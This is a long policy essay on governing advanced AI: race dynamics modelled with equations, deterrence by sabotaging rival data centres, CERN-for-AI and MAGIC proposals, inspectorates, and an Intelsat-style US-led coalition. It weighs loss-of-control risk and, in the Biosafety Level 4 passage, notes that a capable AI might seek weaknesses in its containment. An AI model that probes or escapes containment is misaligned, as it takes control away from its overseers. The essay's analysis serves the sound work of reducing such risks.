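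Ignorance about China is a poor reason for choosing a crash programme over other policies. It is at least as good a reason to spend more on intelligence gathering, which would cost far less and provoke nobody. During the missile gap, American leaders did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so they assumed a large number and built up their own forces to match it. A rival that sees such a build-up can't tell whether it is defensive, and may well respond in kind.

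### How a programme could start the race

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. American leaders started it partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 an American intelligence mission had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. The Soviet Union had only a small bomb programme during the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a top priority, and with the help of spies inside the American project, Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949. The American project therefore had little effect on Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, but spurred on the Soviet Union. A defender of a national AGI project could reply that Stalin already had a programme and was reacting to a bomb that had destroyed a city, which is a much stronger stimulus than US government funding for a project.

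An American AGI programme might change minds in Beijing, partly by showing Chinese leaders that the US government considers AGI decisive, a view many of them may not share at present. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that they care about AI far more than any other technology, but value it for its uses across many industries. If Washington treated AGI as the key to world power, Chinese advocates of a national project would have a stronger argument against officials who prioritise factories.

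Such a programme would also affect the chances of an agreement. In conversations about AI safety, Thompson often hears that America must slow down but can do so only if China does, and that China won't. This argument depends on a prediction about China that events in late 2026 made less certain. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence". In November, after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting added little detail.

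The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. A shorter article on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), also contains the warning. Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs quotes, considers it the strongest language about this danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning does not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it for the journal's own opinion. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, recounts that China had rejected American warnings as "fearmongering" two months earlier. The columnist thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart.

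Statements like these are easy to make, and race advocates are right to give them limited weight, but they have some bearing on what kind of contest this is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint fail unless someone enforces them. Sheehan believes the two countries face this pressure. But he doubts that superintelligence would let its owner disable a rival's nuclear forces, and says nuclear-security specialists have trouble believing it too. If a country can survive coming second and a disaster would hurt everyone, each side may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. The main obstacle is then mistrust, which a declared race would deepen.

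Another reply is that American companies are already racing and Chinese leaders can see their spending, so a government programme would provoke no one new. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) agrees that the American companies are racing, and contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. However, a company that wants customers is less threatening than a state that puts its defence secretary in charge of priorities and names China as the opponent. How much less is a matter of judgement, because Congress did not adopt the proposal and its effect was never tested. China added AGI to its five-year plan anyway, perhaps because the American debate was enough to influence it, or perhaps for its own reasons.

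### Four teams or two

If both countries are racing, merging each country's companies into one national project would leave fewer competitors, which should lower the pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show when this is true and when it isn't.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but a team can gain a great deal by taking risks when μ is small.

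A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss a team feels when another team wins. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI researchers' real position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case all teams face the same choice. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, they pick the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

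To find *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. On the other side, its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

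*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and four companies whose enmity is a fairly mild 0.4, *s* = 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625, and the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent. If governments merge the four into an American project and a Chinese one and enmity stays at 0.4, *ne* is only 0.8, so both projects choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. But if the merger turns commercial rivalry into a struggle between states and enmity rises to 1, *s* = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. Because the merger halves the number of teams, it increases the danger only if enmity more than doubles, to above 0.8.

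Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for the same examples:

| What each team knows | Four teams, *e* = 0.4 | Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | Two teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 64% | 52% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 54% | 35% | 67% |

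Merging helps in every row if enmity stays the same and hurts in every row if enmity rises to the maximum, although the harm is very small when teams know only their own capability. The table also suggests that better intelligence about China could make the race less safe. In all three examples, teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

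When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a limit of 1. This formalizes Aschenbrenner's argument that a longer lead allows more safety. But a project that doubles both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries leaves the winner's safety level unchanged.

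Enmity is an input to the model, so the model cannot predict whether a national project would increase it. Every team in the model is already racing, so it does not help in judging whether China would join. It also leaves out things that would matter in practice, such as teams stealing from each other or following a leader's published work. A merged project draws its capability from the same range as a single company, although pooled computers ought to make it stronger. Success has the same value whoever wins, with no allowance for a winner who uses AI to dominate everyone else. In the forum thread *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator to the model, and one argued that a team may need some kinds of safety to make its system work at all. To the extent that this is true, precautions slow teams less than the model assumes, and the race is less dangerous.

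The numbers are therefore not a forecast, but they are useful for correcting the intuition that fewer competitors must be safer. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams, and they mention joint projects as one way to reduce enmity. A merger between rivals could lower both the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*), whereas a merger of American companies against China would lower *n* but quite possibly raise *e*.

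### Why a bid for monopoly might invite sabotage

Rivals who expect to lose a race can also try to stop the leader. This possibility is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt and Wang had both urged the United States to compete hard with China in AI. The paper supports competition in chips and military uses but opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

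Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue from the position of the state that is behind. If its rival builds superintelligence, the rival may gain overwhelming military power, or it may lose control of the technology and everyone may die. The state that is behind has reason to fear both outcomes, so it need not predict which is more likely before deciding to intervene. It could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. They expect every major power to understand this, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A large secret project in the desert would not stay secret for long and would be an obvious target.

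The gap in computing power strengthens the argument. A country with a good chance of winning the race would rather compete than sabotage its rival, but one that expects to have a small fraction of its rival's chips until at least 2030 has less to lose from sabotage. Centralization makes sabotage more tempting, because a saboteur would have to hit only one project instead of three competing American companies.

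One objection is that nobody would know when to strike. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that it cannot mistake for anything else. Here it would have to act before superintelligence exists, based on evidence about somebody else's training run. It can estimate a site's computing capacity from the cooling towers, but it cannot tell from them what is being trained there. It might attack too early, over a harmless model, or wait too long. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what would provoke which response and by opening data centres to some inspection. These measures would be useful, but they require a good deal of trust between governments, and sabotage is likely because that trust is lacking.

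Sabotage might also fail. A cyberattack may delay a project by only a few weeks, engineers can restore a damaged model from copies, and a government can guard its computers or spread them across many sites. Bombing would do more damage, but China would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power, and American leaders might doubt that it would take that risk. One possible reply is that a state doesn't need to destroy a project to deter it. If the project leads by only a few months, repeated disruption might erase that lead.

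The sabotage argument is harder to combine with the evidence about Chinese aims. If China regards AI mainly as a tool for industry, it has no reason to risk war over an American data centre. If it believes superintelligence would decide the balance of power, it has a reason to attack, but also a reason to race whether or not there is an American programme. Critics of a national project therefore weaken their case if they claim both that China doesn't care about AGI and that it would go to war to stop America from building it. They can avoid the contradiction by arguing that the programme itself would change what China believes.

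The threat would also apply to private companies. If Chinese leaders feared that OpenAI was about to build a system that could disarm them, its private ownership would be unlikely to stop them from acting against it. So the argument favours slower or more open development over fast, secret development, whether a government or a company runs the project. A government could in principle use its authority over a project to let inspectors in. The threat also gives the United States an alternative to winning the race. If it could disrupt a Chinese bid for superintelligence, it would not need to get there first, even if China were close behind or slightly ahead.

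## International laboratories and the several meanings of "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that share the label "CERN for AI". They have four different purposes. Some would give scientists a publicly funded counterweight to the AI companies, and others would create an international body to test models for dangers. Several aim to make Europe more competitive by buying enough computing power for it to build strong models of its own. In the rest, states would build frontier models together. A minister can therefore promise a CERN for AI without having decided whether the new institution should build models or whether anyone else should stop building them.

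Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's overview of the idea, *CERN for AI* (2025). The overview opens with his envy of the physicists' collaboration, which had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. At the time, he wanted more research rather than restraint. He still favours a CERN, but now one for AI safety.

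Some scientists feel a stronger need for a counterweight to AI companies now that these companies have moved into their fields. In September 2026, OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and people were arguing about how the company had obtained and released it. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, urged scientists to organise an institutional response quickly instead of retreating. Such an institution could help researchers use powerful AI on their own terms without trying to build AGI.

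A testing body would need access to other developers' models more than it would need to train its own. Frazier (2024) presents a similar idea in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. He argues that AI is too new for firm rules and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting its risks.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had industry in mind when she announced €200 billion of AI investment in February 2025 and said she wanted to replicate CERN's success. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* points out that Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might play only a limited part because it is outside the EU. Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, replied in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that none of the Commission's initiatives was a CERN.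 An international treaty created CERN, only public money pays for it, and neither industry nor a body like the Commission controls it.

European public money is also funding competing teams rather than a single laboratory. *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* describes a competition run by SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. Up to ten teams start, and after two years at most three remain, each with backing to raise as much as €1 billion for a new frontier lab.

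### A European laboratory without a monopoly

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, outlines a possible European laboratory. Countries could join at different levels, which would make it easier to include a state like Switzerland, and the design has two expert boards. An earlier report from the think tank, *CERN for AI*, published under its former name, the International Center for Future Generations, had called for a structure that balances oversight with quick decision-making. The laboratory's main task would be to make AI trustworthy, and it would pursue several lines of research at once in case some failed.

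Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU already runs its shared supercomputers through one. Creating a Joint Undertaking requires a decision by the EU's Council, which is years faster than having every member country ratify a new treaty like CERN's. But it also ties the laboratory to the EU's institutions, and Cairne thinks CERN works partly because it is independent of them.

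The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years, mainly for computing power. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested roughly nine or ten times as much in 2025 alone. Much of their hardware, however, serves customers and doesn't train new models. A European laboratory with that budget could probably train large models, but it would struggle to keep up with the leaders for long.

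Such a design would not restrain anyone else. OpenAI or a company in Paris could keep training any model it wanted. CERN doesn't restrain anyone either, but this hardly matters in physics, because a country gains little from building a second Large Hadron Collider when its scientists can use the first. It matters more in AI, because a company that builds a second AGI may gain a great deal.

The new laboratory could make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, four teams with an enmity of 0.4 and no knowledge of anyone's capability face a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster. If a public laboratory joins them as an equal competitor, each team's safety level falls from 0.625 to 0.5 (1/(5 × 0.4)), and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent.

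It could make up for this by finding cheaper precautions. Let *k* be the cost of safety in lost speed, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks* instead of *c* − *s*. The original model has *k* = 1. The same reasoning as before then gives

*s* = μ/(*kne*).

If the laboratory joins the race as a fifth team, it has to reduce *k* to 0.8 just to return the danger to its level with four teams. If it reduces *k* to 0.5 and shares its methods, all five teams choose complete safety. If it publishes safety research without entering the race, the number of teams stays at four, so any reduction in *k* makes the race safer.

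This is an argument for a laboratory that studies safety and doesn't try to build the best model. But safety researchers need strong models to study, and the European plan also has a commercial purpose. The International Centre for Future Generations suggested that world-leading trustworthy models could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros. Earning that money would require selling models that compete with the American ones.

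### MAGIC, a laboratory with no competitors

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. The laboratory's member states would forbid everyone else to do so. In its full form, MAGIC would centralize development for the whole world.

Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a model after training is too late, because it may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They want somebody to watch each training run and stop it at the first sign of trouble. They don't believe anyone could supervise many competing labs this closely, so they propose doing all the work in one place.

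The monopoly also makes a different kind of research possible. Nobody fully understands how current models produce their output. Researchers might design AI that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits, but it would probably do less with the same computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues call this loss a "safety tax". In a competitive market, customers choose the more capable system, so the safer design disappears. A laboratory without competitors could accept this loss. Hausenloy and colleagues compare the safer design to unleaded petrol, which became the better product only after governments began to restrict leaded petrol.

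MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the best models at the time. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger models. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

That rule is very demanding, since nobody has yet proved a large general-purpose model safe in any broad sense. MAGIC might never get past its starting point, in which case it would amount to a permanent ban and a research institute. That result could satisfy someone who expects unsafe AGI to kill everybody, but it would not satisfy a government that had joined for the economic benefits.

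Security would be as strict as at a nuclear weapons site. Scientists would work in separate compartments, on computers with no internet connection, and accept checks on their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and they could not take a similar job elsewhere after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They find encouragement in the Manhattan Project, whose nature stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies still found out about the bomb, and a laboratory that hires from every member state would be even harder to protect from those states' intelligence services.

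Even good safety research would be hard to share. Suppose a scientist at MAGIC finds a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller model, which is easier to understand. Anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models might get far more powerful ones. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers in member countries, and some governments would be paying for work they were not allowed to read. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that secrecy and centralization could slow safety research, since a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be somewhat less secure.

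Any country could join. Many would observe the ban and share the benefits, but only a few would take part in the most sensitive research. The first benefits would be scientific discoveries made with specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Discoveries cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. If MAGIC later built general systems that it could control, the members would share the profits. People outside the laboratory could still develop narrow AI, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

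### How members would enforce the ban

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training runs outside MAGIC to 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI used about twenty times as many for GPT-4, so the ban would have covered models already on sale. At ordinary efficiency, roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do a run of that size in a month. Another version has two limits. Developers would have to report runs above the lower limit and accept audits, and could not carry out runs above the higher one.

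Members would order cloud companies, which rent out computers, to block any run above the limit. These companies already track how much computing their customers use, so the order would need little new monitoring. Members would also check one another's compliance. They would later set up a register of AI chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making machines to states that stayed outside or broke the rules.

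A cloud company is a useful gatekeeper only if it is separate from the developer. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be policing itself unless the government sent inspectors. Data centres that large are at least easy to find.

Deciding what the inspectors should look for is harder. The members would care about how capable and how general a model is, but the limit measures only how much computing was used to train it. EvolutionaryScale, a biology company, used slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024. The ban would have covered this fairly narrow system unless the members made an exception. A general model just below the limit would be legal, however capable it was.

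Better algorithms make this second problem worse every year, because developers can get the same abilities from less computing. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit. Suppose that algorithms improve about threefold a year, which is roughly the rate that Aschenbrenner estimated. To hold outsiders at the same level of ability, the limit after *t* years has to be

10²⁴/3*ᵗ*.

After three years, this is 3.7 × 10²² operations, and after six it is 1.4 × 10²¹, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-2. A single H100 could finish that run in about 40 days. Inspectors can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment, but they can't search the world for one chip. A ban would probably slow this process, since companies could no longer test new methods on large models, but it would still become harder to enforce over time. MAGIC would have to use the delay to learn how to make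 AI safe.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for a training ban than they were in 2023. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a ban would not remove copies people already have. If developers can improve such a model with post-training that stays under the limit, they may not need a forbidden run. MAGIC would also have to take over the leading companies' models or start with systems much weaker than those already in circulation.

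Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether their proposal is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries, which together host most advanced AI development, would each ban large training runs within their borders. These countries would then turn their national bans into a treaty, which would provide the basis for the MAGIC laboratory.

They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The comparison gives reason to hope that many states would sign an AGI treaty, but that treaty would need stricter compliance. A country that kept making the chemicals in secret would have slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery, while one that secretly built an AGI it couldn't control might make the treaty a complete failure.

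### Later versions of the ban and the laboratory

Supporters of MAGIC soon connected it to a wider limit on AI. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, combines the laboratory with a global cap on computing power. The cap would let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without having to stay ahead of anyone. The laboratory would allow further advances only after world leaders and AI experts had decided they were safe. A year later, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that begins with a 20-year ban on superintelligence.

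*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further in the same direction. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about uncontrolled AI. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and tracks AI chips to prevent cheating. In these later plans the ban matters more than the laboratory, perhaps because it no longer seems obvious that anyone, even a careful international team, should build the next model soon.

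*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, keeps a larger role for the laboratory. States would sort AI by risk. Developers could get licences for the lower levels, but only an international joint laboratory could work on AI of very high risk. This is more flexible than MAGIC's ban, but someone has to judge a model's risk before it is built. That judgement would probably rest on computing power again, at least in part.

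*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". It covers what the laboratory would do, who would govern it, how it would keep its secrets, and how it would respond if its work revealed a global threat.

A national project has practical advantages because one government can fund it, vet the staff under its own laws, and make decisions quickly. A joint laboratory first needs an agreement among states, and then has to protect its secrets from some of those same states. But a country is less likely to race against or sabotage a laboratory that it partly owns. The choice depends largely on whether leaks or rivals are the greater danger. Speed also has drawbacks if the developers could lose control of the model.

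Cass-Beggs and colleagues look to Biosafety Level 4, the highest grade of containment for work on germs, as a precedent for running the laboratory. Scientists at this level handle viruses like Ebola behind airlocks, in sealed suits with their own air supply, and follow written procedures for every step. This is a better model for daily work than CERN, which has nothing comparable to contain. But dozens of these laboratories exist, mostly under national control, and no international inspectorate oversees them all, so they are not a precedent for restricting dangerous work to one place. A sufficiently capable AI system might also look for weaknesses in its containment, which a virus doesn't do.

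### Brundage's gradual merger

After the 2024 American election, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a CERN for AI lacks support mainly because nobody has a detailed plan that deals with the interests of companies and states. He then sketched his own proposal, in which a small group of companies and countries gradually becomes the leading developer of AI.

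The members would first design chips and data centres that even a powerful state could not break into. Brundage writes that no current AI data centre is both large and secure. The members would then combine their work on safety. Companies would search one another's models for flaws, and outside scientists could examine the best models without being able to copy them. The public would have a say in how much risk to accept, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of ability.

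They would only then pool their computers and trade secrets to build AI far beyond human level. Finally, they would give the world access to it, often through weaker versions. Brundage puts security and safety before capability because reckless groups could steal poorly protected new capabilities, and rapid advances without a clear safety plan could easily go wrong. He accepts that these stages would overlap in practice.

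Unlike MAGIC, this project would begin without a monopoly. Competing with it might remain legal for years, and smaller AI projects would stay outside its scope. Brundage expects it to pull ahead because it would have more computers and more talented people than anyone else. It could then slow down when safety required it, as long as the strongest outsider remained far enough behind. Forethought wants a joint project partly for the same room to slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long hoped for a scientific collaboration as AGI approaches, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

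Brundage's best idea is for companies to begin with small commitments and increase them in turn. One company might devote 1 per cent of its computing power to the project, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3 per cent, and so on. A company that cheated would gain only a little at each step. Companies could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have joined.

This works well for computing power, since a disappointed company can take its share back, but less well for trade secrets, because a company can't make its competitors forget a training method. Brundage suggests dividing the secrets among separate teams, but worries that too much division would destroy the openness that makes outsiders trust the project. Competition authorities might also have to give special permission before rival companies could cooperate so closely.

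He recognizes that concentrated capabilities could lead to concentrated power. He would keep the technology concentrated but spread decision-making widely, requiring more approvals for the most important decisions. People chosen by lot might make some decisions, because a country with a secret AI project could otherwise use its vote to hold the others back.

Brundage doesn't settle which companies could sell the resulting AI, and he is unsure what to do about military uses. Companies and defence ministries would want answers before they joined, so his sketch isn't yet the detailed plan that he finds missing. Its early stages are more practical. He notes that a Manhattan Project for AI would probably need the same investment in security, so governments could start on it before they agreed on who should own AGI. For the same reason, a data centre built for an international project could end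 up serving a national one.

### Why states might refuse to join

The obvious objection to a joint laboratory is that the most important countries will stay out. Brundage concedes that the United States and China have little or no trust in each other. He hopes that both would prefer a shared project to an expensive military competition, and that smaller countries would join to get access to the technology and some influence over it. Under his plan, the United States would lead from the start, together with close allies and the countries most important to chip production, and the question of China's participation would have to be settled soon.

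In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China would both do best by jointly backing the world's leading AI laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this kind of merger between rivals. Each country's scientists could also see what the other's were doing.

But the two governments would see only what happened in the shared building. Neither could be sure that the other had no second laboratory, so they would still have to check each other's chips and data centres. The bargain would also be uneven, because the United States has far more computing power and would be giving up a better chance of winning. It would appeal to American leaders only if they thought that the race could end in disaster for everyone, or that their lead wouldn't last. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence,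 which is a much smaller commitment than building it together.

The pessimists have some historical evidence. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, refused. Brundage admits that his plan resembles Baruch's and might fail in the same way. But he argues that companies, not armies, created modern AI, and that a few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. Those suppliers give a coalition some power over countries that refuse to join, as long as China can't replace them.

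Other critics object to a single institution even if states would accept it. Brookings considers it premature to consolidate the international governance of AI, and thinks that many decentralized efforts better suit such a complex and fast-changing technology. Such experimentation works when people can recover from their mistakes, but it is less reassuring if one mistake could be irreversible. However, a single laboratory can also make the wrong choice, and would impose it on everyone. If it settled on a mistaken theory of safety, no rival could show that another one worked.

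### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some safety advocates want the ban without the laboratory. They argue that governments would probably build a new lab that tries to catch up with the companies, which would do little for safety. They think a laboratory that replaced the companies would help, but they don't expect the companies to agree to a merger. They see a lack of enforcement, rather than of research, as the main problem, so they want states to agree on limits for all developers and set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

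Inspectors could visit data centres in many countries, check how companies use their chips, and report forbidden training runs, which a laboratory can't do. MAGIC would need these inspections to enforce its monopoly. But if they were reliable, the treaty could stop dangerous training runs whether or not MAGIC existed.

The laboratory's defenders still have two good arguments. States might accept a ban more readily if they expected the laboratory to produce medicines and profits later. Somebody also has to learn how to control very capable AI, which may be impossible without building some. The second argument is persuasive only if the laboratory can do this work safely, and people who doubt that will prefer a halt and an inspectorate, at least for now.

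The two institutions could also work together. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, describes an international agency that would monitor computing while a CERN for AI did all frontier training in one facility. Only countries that made verifiable promises about their use of computing could import large numbers of chips. The agency would supervise how the laboratory shared its models. Belfield also combines inspection with a joint project, which the United States would lead with its allies. He adds national regulation and an agreement on chips, and doesn't expect governments to set up all four at once.

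It is unclear whether a treaty or an agency should come first. Supporters of inspection usually favour starting with a treaty, and the ozone agreements roughly followed this order, moving from a general convention in 1985 to binding limits two years later. But states founded the nuclear agency, the IAEA, in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and gave it much wider inspection duties once the treaty was in force. Governments could likewise set up a modest AI inspectorate now and decide later what to forbid and whether to build a laboratory.

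## A US-led coalition project modelled on Intelsat

In January 2026 Forethought published a plan for the United States and eight allies to build AGI in a single project. The United States would hold just over half the votes, and the member countries would restrict frontier training outside the project in their territory. The plan is meant to restrain AI development while keeping the American lead, which MAGIC would end and the American commissioners wanted their Manhattan Project to extend. Forethought calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation through which the American government shared a technology it could have developed alone.

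### How Intelsat worked

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961. Two days later, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both in May.

The telephone company AT&T already had plans for a satellite network, but it would mainly have carried calls between America and Europe. The US government wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global system with other countries. The president chose three of its 15 directors. In Forethought's history of Intelsat, Hadshar and William MacAskill find that allies had put no substantial pressure on the US to share. But a system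 imposed by the US would have been poor propaganda, and other countries had to agree to host ground stations.

The founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It first took legal effect for 11 states, including the Vatican, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The estimates included long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share, which began at 60.1 per cent. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17 per cent, and the rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent.

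No important decision could pass without American support, but 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, also needed 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the Americans had to persuade some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days about satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. European governments could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

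The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Everyone expected Europe to have better technology, and so a stronger position, by then. The permanent agreement, in force from February 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much Americans used the system. COMSAT, which had managed Intelsat from the start, had lost that role by 1979.

The United States also lost its guaranteed veto. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, the American governor could block a proposal under the first rule. But if all but three of the board's roughly 20 governors agreed, they could overrule the Americans under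 the second.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, partly because a 1965 presidential directive barred US launches of competing communications satellites, and Europe had no suitable launcher of its own until 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. The intergovernmental body, ITSO, survives with 149 member states and oversees the private company, according to its *About us* page.

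### The version for AGI

The founders of the AGI project would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and companies could buy shares later, but only governments would vote. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, because including it would make it harder for China to join.

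The project would hire one or more existing labs to do training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, and would own the resulting models. The larger runs should put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. They would also make AGI arrive sooner, a drawback that Forethought accepts in return for more control over the last stages.

The plan's summary and the draft treaty in its appendix set different terms for labs outside the project. Under the summary, members would ban all frontier training by these labs. The draft treaty is milder and would require a developer in a member country to get the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The developer would also have to let inspectors check that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. MAGIC's limit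 was a thousand times lower, with no exception for approved runs.

A country that did not join the project, but trained no forbidden models and attacked no members, would be "in good standing". It would get some of the profits, paid access to certain models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the shares for such countries, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of all shares. The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members but not for countries in good standing. Its example of a frontier chip is the ageing H100. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

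### One vote, counted several ways

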